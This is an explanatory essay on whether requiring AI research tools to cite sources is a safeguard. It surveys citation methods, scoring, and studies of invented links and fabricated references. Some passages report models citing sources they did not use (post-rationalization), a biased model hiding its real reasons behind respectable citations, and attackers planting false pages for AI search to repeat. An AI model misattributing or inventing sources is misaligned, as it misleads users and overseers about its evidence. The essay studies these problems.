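# Source-traceable outputs as a safeguard in AI research and reasoning tools

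## What source-traceable outputs are and why they are proposed as a safeguard

A source-traceable output is AI-written text in which each factual claim cites a source that a reader can open and compare with the claim. A citation requirement is a rule that a tool may state a factual claim only if it cites such a source. AI search engines and research assistants already attach links to much of what they write. Some people who build AI tools for research and reasoning want to make citations mandatory. They hope this will help readers catch more of the tools' mistakes and make the tools less useful to people who mean harm.

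Suppose a user asks a research tool what the blogger Scott Alexander thinks about changing minds with facts. The tool answers that Alexander believes logical debate favours whoever is right and rhetoric does not. It follows this claim with a link to Alexander's essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). The supporting passage is a long way down the page: "Logical debate has one advantage over narrative, rhetoric, and violence: it's an asymmetric weapon." The user reads the lines around it and sees that the paraphrase is fair.

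Comparing the claim with its source matters as much as having the link. If the tool had written that Alexander thinks facts are "toothless", the same link would have worked and the user would have found the word on the page. But the word is Tim Harford's, a writer Alexander quotes in order to disagree with him. Even with the fair paraphrase, a link to Alexander can only confirm what he wrote, not whether he is right about debate.

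A citation requirement can be a single line of instructions. One experiment in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) used AI-Q, a deep research agent (a system that runs many searches and writes a long cited report). The researchers added one sentence to the prompt of its coordinating component: "However, do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." For stricter enforcement, a developer could have a separate program delete any sentence without a link.

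Other proposals go well beyond requiring citations. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that AI agents supply a "justificatory audit trail". On request, the agent would explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how it vetted and weighed the evidence, and under what conditions the conclusion would no longer hold. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes provenance tracing, which would let a reader follow any claim back through its chain of citations to the original data. A citation requirement is modest by comparison, which is part of its appeal, because a builder can impose it right away.

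### The dual-use objection

The case for treating citations as a safeguard is part of a small field called "AI for epistemics", where "epistemics" means how people find out what is true and decide what to believe. Lukas Finnveden explains the motive in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He argues that most of the danger lies in mistakes, because very few powerful people want AI systems to seize control or humanity to die out. If he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about AI takeover, he would more than halve his own estimate of its probability.

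A common objection to this case is that the same tools will help propagandists, attackers and companies racing to build stronger AI. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, takes this objection seriously and describes two versions of it. The first is that understanding the world better helps people reach their goals, including bad ones. A group with much better forecasting or negotiation tools than its rivals could use them to gain an illegitimate advantage or, in the extreme case, to grab power. The second applies even if no user means harm. Work on these tools may draw money and attention to AI in general, and a system that forecasts well may also plan well, which 80,000 Hours considers a dangerous ability.

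The replies vary in strength. On speed, 80,000 Hours points out that a few small projects add very little to the billions already going into AI, and that builders can choose safer applications, such as fact-checking over strategic planning or persuasion. That seems right but incomplete. On harmful users, it guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most bad decisions come from misunderstanding, which better tools would reduce. This argument is about averages, so it does little to address harms that a handful of people can cause, and 80,000 Hours grants that the generalisation will fail for some tools. It advises looking at each tool's misuse risks and preferring projects that are "more robust to misuse". It doesn't specify what would make a tool robust, but a citation requirement is one candidate.

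Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives a reason to build the robustness into the design. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, and responsible builders tend to have more of both. As AI systems take over development, the scarce input becomes computing power, which a propagandist can buy as easily as a newspaper can, so responsible builders would lose much of their advantage. Honest use would then keep an advantage only if the way the tools work, or the way readers treat them, favours it.

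### Why a tool might favour the truth

Alexander's essay is an early statement of the hope that some methods of persuasion can favor the truth. Harford had argued that facts often fail to persuade people, and had suggested using human-interest stories and engaging documentaries to make them curious about science. Alexander replied that anyone can make a documentary. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good filmmakers, the audience gets no closer to the truth. Alexander calls such methods symmetric weapons and includes rhetoric and violence among them. He considers logical debate asymmetric because, done properly, it can only prove things that are true, which gives the side that is right an advantage.

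Finnveden applies much the same idea to AI and calls it "asymmetric persuasion". He wants an AI's ability to persuade people of true things to be high relative to its ability to persuade people of anything at all. Ordinary product development may not deliver this, because developers can easily measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind but find it much harder to measure whether the change was for the better.

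Finnveden suggests that this might come from a shift in what people are willing to believe. They would grow more sceptical of unsupported statements from an AI, but would go on believing statements that come with an argument broken into parts, some of which somebody has spot-checked. He is writing about scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check directly, and he does not mention citations. But a link to a source is about the simplest checkable support there is, so his reasoning applies fairly well to citations too.

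The safeguard would require the tool to attach a source to every claim. True claims usually have good sources and false ones usually lack them, so a liar would have to find a bad source, misrepresent a good one or drop the claim. Readers used to sourced text would then give little weight to unsourced text. Forethought's sketch of provenance tracing relies on this last step. In that sketch, people could treat unsourced AI outputs as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to audit. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), also by Finnveden, considers the extreme case, in which a solid enough justification accompanies each of a model's answers. Why the model wrote an answer would then matter less, because a reader could assess the evidence instead of the model's trustworthiness.

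Each step depends on readers behaving in a certain way, and Alexander acknowledges that the conditions are demanding. His claim for logic holds where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, which he says may never happen in real life. His minimum conditions for a useful debate include two people who have chosen to talk, who each accept that they might be wrong, and who have no audience to play to. He also wants them to have a smartphone within reach so they can settle simple factual questions on Wikipedia, which is the closest the essay comes to requiring citations. These conditions are very different from those of someone skimming a forty-page AI report before a meeting.

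The essay also uses Harford's example of tobacco companies, which paid for accurate research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking. A citation requirement would still have allowed all of these studies.

Experiments on AI persuasion give the hope limited support. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs, which the researchers took as a sign that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, a model's prior beliefs can be false, and judges who compared arguments in pairs tended to rate those that contradicted the model's beliefs as higher in quality. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true positions had an advantage only in certain circumstances.

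### More reliable, or harder to misuse?

People who call a citation requirement a safeguard may mean that it makes honest users' results more reliable (the reliability claim) or that it stops or hinders people who intend harm (the misuse claim). They often conflate the two.

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, is a clear example of the reliability claim. One of its commandments is never to fabricate citations. The agent must look up every bibliography entry, confirm the exact title, full author list, year and venue, and never write a reference from memory. The guide justifies this rule on the grounds that AI systems are known to invent plausible but incorrect references. The argument does not involve an adversary, since the user wants the errors found and is willing to help find them.

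Deterrence is the best available explanation of how requiring traceable sources could limit misuse by people who want errors to stay hidden. In *Design Sketches*, Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changed incentives, because people have less reason to lie when they know a lie will make them look bad. *AI for AI for Epistemics* extends this argument to toolmakers. Someone with an agenda could build a product that appears neutral but quietly steers its users, and an audit trail that outsiders can inspect should make that less attractive.

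Such deterrence is plausible for politicians, companies and others with a reputation to protect. It is much weaker against anonymous accounts, and Forethought makes an allowance for anonymous speakers in its own description of a high-honesty society. In a footnote to another essay, on how AI could improve or wreck people's grasp of what is true, Forethought suggests that provenance is hard to fake and that tools for tracing it may inherently favour the defence. Forethought adds that it has not explored the area deeply, so the footnote is weak support for a security claim.

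A more basic difficulty, which Alexander's vocabulary tends to hide, is that people with harmful aims can need the truth too. He writes of weapons that are stronger in the hands of "the good guys" because the good guys have the truth on their side. That may often hold in a public argument about what is right, but a person who wants to culture a dangerous pathogen also needs the correct strain and temperature. The better the rule works as a check on errors, the more useful the tool becomes to this person, so for such users the reliability claim counts against the misuse claim.

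### Four kinds of misuse

What the rule would have to achieve therefore depends on what the person is after.

Forethought lists several ways people could use AI to mislead others: well-written propaganda tailored to its readers, material that casts doubt on trustworthy institutions, and large numbers of readable reports that distract from something important. A citation requirement would help here only if it made a false impression harder to create than a true one, even when the writer builds the false impression entirely from true statements.

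Others want dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen or break into a network, for their own use rather than to convince an audience. To stop them, the requirement would have to keep true, well-documented answers from them, or at least prevent the tool from supplying steps that no published source contains.

People with no malicious intent may accelerate risky research. A company racing to build stronger AI, for example, wants the same quick, accurate literature review as everyone else. Finnveden distinguishes AI that helps people understand and predict the world from AI that helps them build new technologies, and suspects, without being confident, that it would be good for the first kind to advance ahead of the second. Requiring citations might slightly favor the first kind, because an engineer can usually learn from a test whether a claim was right, while a policy analyst may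 have little besides the sources. Still, to count as a safeguard, the requirement would have to speed up risky research less than it speeds up work on making that research safe.

The last kind is planting falsehoods for the tool to repeat. The culprit doesn't need to use the tool, only to publish something false where its searches will find it, and the tool then repeats it with a link attached. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) shows that material on sites where ordinary accounts can post reaches both the citations and the answers of AI search products. Marchal and colleagues worry about AI agents that generate what looks like several independent sources in agreement. To prevent this kind of misuse, a citation requirement would have to lead the tool or the reader to reject the planted page, but citing any page satisfies the bare rule. The requirement could even do harm, because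 a tool that must cite something may choose a planted falsehood over a truth for which it found no source. Davis Kingsley's warning, recorded in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, that a strategy can also be asymmetric in favour of the bad guys applies here.

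## How AI tools attach sources to claims, and how accuracy is scored

How much a citation requirement can achieve depends partly on where a tool gets its links. Most research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question rather than from its training alone. In the usual pattern, which Willison (2025) describes in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, the tool finds passages that might be relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model may still answer from its training or make details up.

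### From search to citation

Errors can enter at every step, starting with the search. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a set of test questions and scoring rules that many later researchers have used. For some of the questions, their software split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and gave the model the five best matches. On one question set, those five passages contained only 56.8% of the answers. For the rest, the model had to leave a gap or rely on memory, and a claim from memory may have no source among the passages.

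In a simple system, one model then reads the passages and writes the answer. Deep research agents split this work among several components. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* examines three open-source systems in which one component finds pages and shortens them, another turns the results into notes with citations, and a coordinating component assembles the report. The researchers compare this to a game of telephone. At any stage, a component may write a sentence that has no basis in what it received, or one that rests on material that had already lost its citation. It may also drop the citation from well-sourced material, or keep only some of the citations a sentence needs.

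In Nvidia's AI-Q, copying snippets word for word went wrong in 3.8% of the sampled cases. Summaries of a whole batch of search results went wrong in 62.0%, and notes, which AI-Q leaves to a small open-weights model, in 70.8%. Many of these mistakes never reached the reader. Of those that did, 84.7% began with the coordinating component, and most were citation mistakes rather than fabrications. The figures are rough because they come from an AI judge (GPT-5 mini) that agreed with human labels on 76% of sentences. But giving the coordinating component raw snippets instead of notes improved the citations by a few percentage points. Gao and colleagues found something similar in 2023. When they gave GPT-3.5 ten summaries instead of five full passages, its answers got slightly better but its citations got worse.

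### Four ways to attach the link

Researchers mainly use two scores to compare citation methods. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by the sources they cite.

The simplest method is to have the model write the citation along with the sentence. Gao and colleagues numbered the passages in the prompt and told the model to put the right numbers after each statement. On ambiguous factual questions, a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 reached 73.6% recall and 72.5% precision this way. This method alone prevents few citation errors. A model that writes out titles or web addresses can produce a fabricated reference, a citation to something that never existed, and the developer needs a link-checking tool to catch it. Numbered passages largely solve that problem because software can reject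 a number that matches no passage. The model can still omit a citation or produce a misattribution, a citation to a real source that does not support the claim.

Alternatively, the model can write its text first, and another program can then find sources for it. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes one such system, RARR, which searches for evidence about finished text and edits whatever the evidence does not support. A program that chooses among documents it has found can't invent one. The main danger is misattribution, because the program searches for a match to an existing sentence, and even the closest match may not support it. When Gao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer from memory and then attached the best-matching passage to each statement, citation recall and precision both fell to 26.7%, although the answers were almost as accurate as before.

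Adding citations in a second pass works much better if the text was written from retrieved passages. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a test in which researchers removed the citations from Llama-3.1-70B's answers and had a separate 8-billion-parameter model choose new ones. Precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%, while recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8%. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found the opposite trade-off. On a set of fact-checking claims, their second-pass method found 74% of the expected sources, with a correctness score of 75%. Citing while writing found only 27% of the sources but scored 94% for correctness. They ran nearly everything on the small Llama-3.1-8B and used different techniques for the two approaches, so the timing of the citation may explain less of the gap than the technique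 does.

A more demanding method selects source passages before writing any sentences. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues had a model copy relevant passages from the source documents, group them by what would fit in one sentence, and then write one sentence from each group in turn. Their software checked each passage against the documents and discarded any it could not find. The remaining passages served as the citations. This rules out invented quotations and gives nearly every sentence a source from the start.

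The results depended on the task. When Google's Gemini wrote long answers to questions, an automatic judge found support for 78.7% of sentences, up from 49.8% when the model cited as it wrote. When the model summarised several documents, support fell from 88.7% to 79.5%. The citations were far shorter in both tasks, and Slobodkin and colleagues report that this cut the effort of checking by more than half.

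A model can still stretch a quotation's meaning when it paraphrases, or fill in details from memory. *VeriTrace* (2026) reduces this risk by showing its writing component only the planned points and the exact quotations assigned to them. Even an exact quotation can mislead out of context, and the faulty 3.8% of snippets in AI-Q were all of this kind. *DeepSurvey* (2026) combines methods by assigning papers to each section before writing, checking the citations after every paragraph, and having the model try again if a check finds an error.

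In the remaining method, software produces the pointer. Anthropic released a feature of this kind for developers in January 2025. According to its *Citations* documentation, the developer supplies the documents and the software splits them into sentences. Claude, Anthropic's model, marks the sentences that support each claim, and the software converts those marks into locations and copies the quoted text. If the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the claim that the grass is green comes back with the first sentence and a pointer to characters 0 to 20. For a PDF, the pointer gives page numbers.

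As of May 2026, Anthropic described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". An Anthropic developer guide also says the feature will not cite a document or location that the developer did not supply. That rules out fabricated references and misquotation. Claude can still cite a sentence that does not support the claim, or cite nothing. Anthropic tells developers who extract data this way to check that every value has a citation, because the feature doesn't guarantee one. A citation also doesn't show that the document itself is reliable. The sample request in the documentation includes the note "This is a trustworthy document", but that is text a developer typed.

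A program can therefore guarantee that a source exists and that a quotation is exact. None of these methods guarantees that the source supports the sentence, because that depends on what both mean. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found factual support for only 39% to 77% of citations by eleven models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 families. To enforce more than the presence of a link, a developer needs a way to measure support.

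### Precision and recall

The standard definition of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement *s* is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, *s*", where P is the source passage. The listener must first work out what the statement means in context. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot asked about George Harrison's first solo album answers "he was 25 years old", which in context means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth and the album's release date but not his age. The claim still counts as attributable because a listener can calculate his age from the two dates.

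Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality to other measures, so a false claim can pass their test if it links to an inaccurate page that supports it.

Gao and colleagues turned the idea into formulas that a computer can apply. Let C be the set of passages cited for a statement *s*. Let φ(passages, *s*) equal 1 if a language model trained for the task judges that the passages entail the statement, and 0 if not. Then:

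- The recall of *s* is 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(C, *s*) = 1, with all the passages in C joined together. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(C without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, *c* cannot support the statement alone and the other citations don't need it.
- The precision of *c* is 1 if the recall of *s* is 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

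Citation recall is averaged over all statements, and citation precision over all citations. A second link that supports the claim by itself carries no penalty, because people often cite more than one source for an important point.

Suppose a tool writes ten sentences, each making one claim that needs a source, and attaches a total of 12 citations to eight of them. The sources fully support six claims, so recall is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. Those six claims have nine citations, of which seven help support them and two are irrelevant. The other three citations score zero because their claims aren't fully supported, even if they support part of a claim. Precision is therefore 7 ÷ 12, or 58%. Some researchers combine the two scores into their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), as in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024). In this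 example, the harmonic mean is 59%.

Suppose the developer enforces a citation requirement by deleting every sentence without a link. This removes two sentences and raises recall to 6 ÷ 8, or 75%, although the remaining claims are no better supported. If the tool instead attaches one irrelevant link to each of the two sentences, recall stays at 60% and precision drops to 7 ÷ 14, or 50%. Both versions satisfy the rule and can make the tool's answers look better sourced, but neither improves the existing citations.

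The scores also depend on the scoring method. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a sentence credit if sources cited in nearby sentences support it, and counts a citation as precise if it supports any claim in its sentence. If sources cited nearby support the two unlinked claims in the example, recall becomes 80%. If each of the three citations with partial support backs a smaller claim within its sentence, precision becomes 10 ÷ 12, or 83%.

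Some of this leniency is reasonable, because few writers repeat a citation after every sentence. The scorer in *DEER* (2025) traces an unlinked claim back to a source cited earlier in the report, and Onweller and colleagues apply a citation to all the unlinked sentences before it in the same passage. A program that deletes unlinked sentences would remove many that these scorers accept.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

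A citation can pass all of these tests and still mislead readers about where an answer came from. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany. The model may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal influence on the statement. No one can tell from the answer alone whether the document had that influence, because the text would look the same either way.

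Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents, on real user questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The bare phrase is not evidence for the answer, so a model that relied on its original source should not switch to the altered passage. Among answers in which the phrase reappeared, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

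These rates come from tests designed to mislead the model, so they don't mean that 57% of its ordinary citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared each result with a run with nothing planted. On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, planting four words in an uncited passage moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims. On a set of web documents, it did so for only 3%. The comparison also showed how researchers could overstate the failure rate. If the altered passage already supports another sentence, the model will probably cite it somewhere in the answer anyway, and counting those citations as failures would have put the rate at 79% to 90%.

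Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the test can be interpreted another way. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned the Joker, the model cited that summary instead. But the model had been told to answer only from the passages, and the summary now contained those words. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many cases were like this. The experiments show that a little overlapping wording can redirect a citation, but they don't measure how often models ignore their sources in normal use.

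van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the runs, and measured whether it became more likely to open a citation or end the sentence. The decision relied heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. By amplifying the components involved, they could restore more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, which suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. The irrelevant documents were randomly chosen facts, though, so matching names would usually have been enough to tell them apart. Harder documents might have required the model to do more.

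Training a model to find correct answers does not seem to reduce post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. Two were about as prone to post-rationalization as the original model, and one was slightly worse. Some developers now reward citations too. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) base a fifth of a research agent's total training reward on citation quality, but this rewards a good match between claim and source, which a model can achieve without having used the source.

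Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) argue in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* that a citation only has to support the answer, even if the source played no part in producing it. That seems right for a reader who wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany. But it is not enough for someone using citations to trace how a model reached a recommendation, as in the audit trails that Marchal and colleagues propose. If a cited study turns out to be wrong, unfaithful citations won't show whether the recommendation depended on it. And if a developer has secretly biased the model towards one conclusion, the model can cite respectable sources that support it without revealing the real reason for the recommendation.

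Some ways of citing make this worse. Wallat and colleagues point out that adding sources to finished text is unfaithful by design, because the sources could not have influenced the text. Passages selected before writing do influence the text, but a model that already favours an answer can still select passages that support it.

### Conclusions that no source states

A strict rule is hard to apply when a tool combines sources to reach a conclusion that none of them contains. Arithmetic is the easy case. Rashkin and colleagues consider the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, given running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the three films. Their definition allows this reasoning, although the listener has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

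Suppose each running time came from a different page and the tool cited all three pages. If the judge could add the times, ALCE's formulas would give full credit to the claim and to each citation, because the total depends on every page. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) describes a scorer that tests a claim against each cited source separately. Applied strictly, that method would find that none of the three pages fully supports the claim, even though the claim and its links are correct.

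Most useful conclusions require more than adding up figures from sources. Suppose one report records that a hospital has enough generator fuel for 48 hours, and another that the last flood closed the road to the hospital for four days. A good research tool would warn that a similar flood could leave the hospital without power. Neither report contains this warning, which also assumes that the flood would cut the mains supply and that fuel can arrive only by that road. The instructions for the AI judge in *CompareDR* (2026) allow several sources to support a claim jointly but forbid the judge to infer missing premises, so the warning lacks support by that standard. The scheme in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* would class it as a hallucination, the same category it uses for claims the model made up.

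Under a strict citation requirement, the tool could drop the warning. The reader would then get two accurate facts and might never connect them. The tool could also satisfy the rule by wrongly citing one of the reports as the source of the warning. This misattribution would be hard to spot because the link would lead to a real report about the right hospital.

It is better to cite the two facts, state the assumptions, and present the warning as the tool's own inference. The reader can then check the facts against the reports and judge the reasoning. But the warning would have no link, so the rule needs an exception. *Nomad* (2026) describes a research system that leaves unsupported claims uncited rather than giving them irrelevant sources, which is honest but breaks a strict citation requirement. The instructions in *ReportBench* (2025) for finding uncited statements exclude opinions and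 analysis. Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their training criteria, which include supporting documents for factual points but not for points about comparison or reasoning.

Such an exception has to be narrow, or a tool could label any claim it can't source as analysis. A developer might allow an unlinked conclusion only where the tool lists the premises, links the factual ones and marks the rest as assumptions. Software could check that the list and the links are there, but someone would still have to decide whether the fuel does come by that road.

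## Citations to sources that do not exist

A developer can rule out fabricated references by letting a model cite only documents the software has supplied. Many commercial tools search the open web instead, and their models can still produce web addresses that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measures how often this happens in products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

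### How often links lead nowhere

Rao and colleagues started with DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Other researchers had already collected answers from 23 AI systems, and Rao's team analysed those from ten. Two were deep research agents, and the other eight were search-augmented models, which run one search and then answer. The paper gives a total of 53,090 links, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger number seems to cover the whole DRBench collection.

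A program requested each address. If the site returned an error or the connection failed, the program looked the address up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant the page had existed and later disappeared. If the archive had no copy, Rao and colleagues concluded that the AI system had probably invented the address.

| System | Links | Did not open | Did not open and no archived copy |
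|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
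| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

By this test, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links, and in total between 5% and 18% of links did not open. All ten systems date from 2024 or 2025, so they are well behind the models in use in December 2026.

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over many rounds of searching and writing. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search-augmented models, so the gap may be due more to how Google built its agent than to deep research in general. Gemini's reports averaged 113 links, of which about 15 were probably invented.

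The four GPT models in the table produced about 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of those pages. If the models had been citing real search results, a few of the dead pages should have been in the archive. Rao and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were making up the addresses, though they couldn't inspect the products to confirm it.

A second study collected 168,021 links that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave in answers to 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of the links did not open. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude. By subject, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate was highest in medicine, at 17.4%.

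Rao and colleagues do not report how many of these links the models invented. They also took the links from the search data that each company's software returned, not from the text of the answers, so some may never have appeared as citations. The second study is therefore better evidence that search tools return dead links than that models invent links.

### Are these rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues go too far in calling their estimates of invented links "conservative lower bounds", mainly because their test counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before the Wayback Machine copied it. Suppose a system has 100 dead links, of which it invented 60, and the archive holds copies of 30 of the 40 real pages. The test would report 70 inventions. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote, but in describing their method they wrongly treat gaps in the archive as a reason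 the true rate might be higher rather than lower.

The paper also argues that the program did not count a link as dead if the site refused the request, as academic publishers' sites often do with automated visitors. Refusals made up 7% to 17% of the links in the second study. Rao and colleagues later opened a sample of 383 of them in a real browser and found that 99.7% were not dead, which suggests that leaving out the refusals hid almost no dead links.

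The same browser test illustrates a better argument for an undercount. For most of the refused links, the browser reached only a paywall or a blocking page. That shows that the publisher's site works, but not that the article exists, because a site may refuse a request for an invented article in the same way. Some sites also return an ordinary page instead of an error when an address is wrong.

There are errors in both directions, and nobody has measured which is larger. The 3% to 13% range is a reasonable estimate, but the true rate could be lower. The share of links that do not open is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the archive. It is also closer to measuring what a citation requirement is supposed to provide, since a reader can't check a claim against a missing page, whether the page disappeared or never existed.

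### Letting the model repair its links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can run on its own links. It labels each link as live, dead (page not found, but an archived copy exists), probably invented (page not found and no archived copy) or unknown. They gave three models the program and 435 of the expert questions, and let the models check and replace their links over several rounds. The share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

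These are large improvements, although the final figures are probably a little too good. Another table in the paper classes 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links as dead and a further 1.8% as probably invented. That table covers every link the model proposed, so it may include some that GPT-5.1 dropped before it finished.

The unknown links matter more. They made up 10% of Gemini's links and about 20% of those from the other two models, usually because a site blocked the program, required payment or did not respond in time. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from the earlier study in a browser. About a third showed a normal page, 57% showed a paywall or a block, and 11% were dead. If 11% of GPT-5.1's unknown links after the repair were also dead, about 2% of all its links would still be dead and not flagged by the tool.

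How well the repair works also depends on the model. In an early trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano ran the tool, received its warnings and proposed many of the same links again. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links did not work, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. A developer could avoid this by having ordinary software delete every link that fails. But under a strict citation requirement, the claim would have to be deleted too, even if it was true and the page had only moved.

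It would be better to keep models from inventing citations. Rao and colleagues propose letting a model cite only the addresses of pages it has visited, which applies the numbered-passage approach to the open web. They suspect that OpenAI's agent may already do something like this.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Fabricated references also spread when people copy them from AI tools into their own work. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

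The software searched for each cited title in an index built from two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. The language model GPT-4o mini then removed entries that were not academic works and cleaned up titles that the software had extracted badly. That left 1.54% without a match, and a Google Scholar search found some of those.

A reference that still has no match after these checks is not necessarily fake. It may be an obscure book or a garbled title. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the total number of invented references without identifying individual ones. The share of references without a match was fairly stable until late 2022, before chatbots became common, and they attributed the later increase to AI. By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming that the trend continued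 to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

Subtracting the earlier rate removes many ordinary errors, so Zhao and colleagues have a better case than Rao and colleagues for calling their figure a lower bound. Their software also misses fakes that combine a real title with the wrong authors. They found more unmatched references in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavy AI use, which supports the link to AI. Still, the estimate would be inflated if something else made references harder to match after 2022, such as databases being slow to index the newest papers.

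On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Most affected papers therefore look normal, with one or two fake references in a long list.

Existing checks caught few invented references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 papers that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But arXiv does not systematically check reference lists, so the moderators were probably reacting to other faults. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references got through moderation. Journals also kept 85.3% of the references without a match in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that they later published. That figure may overstate the journals' failure, because some of these references may be to real but obscure works, which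 the journals had no reason to remove.

Relying on a language model's memory for this checking would be a mistake. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of the references they generated. When the study had models judge whether references were real, the models were right only 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing.

Purpose-built checkers do much better, but fake citations found in actual papers are harder to spot than those generated for tests. *CiteAudit* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026), as described by Rao and colleagues, collected 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations and built a checking system from several AI agents. The system was 97% accurate on the generated fakes and 90% accurate on cases from actual papers. GPT-5.2's score, which combines the share of fakes it catches with the share of its flagged citations that are fake, fell from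 96% on the first test to 33% on the second.

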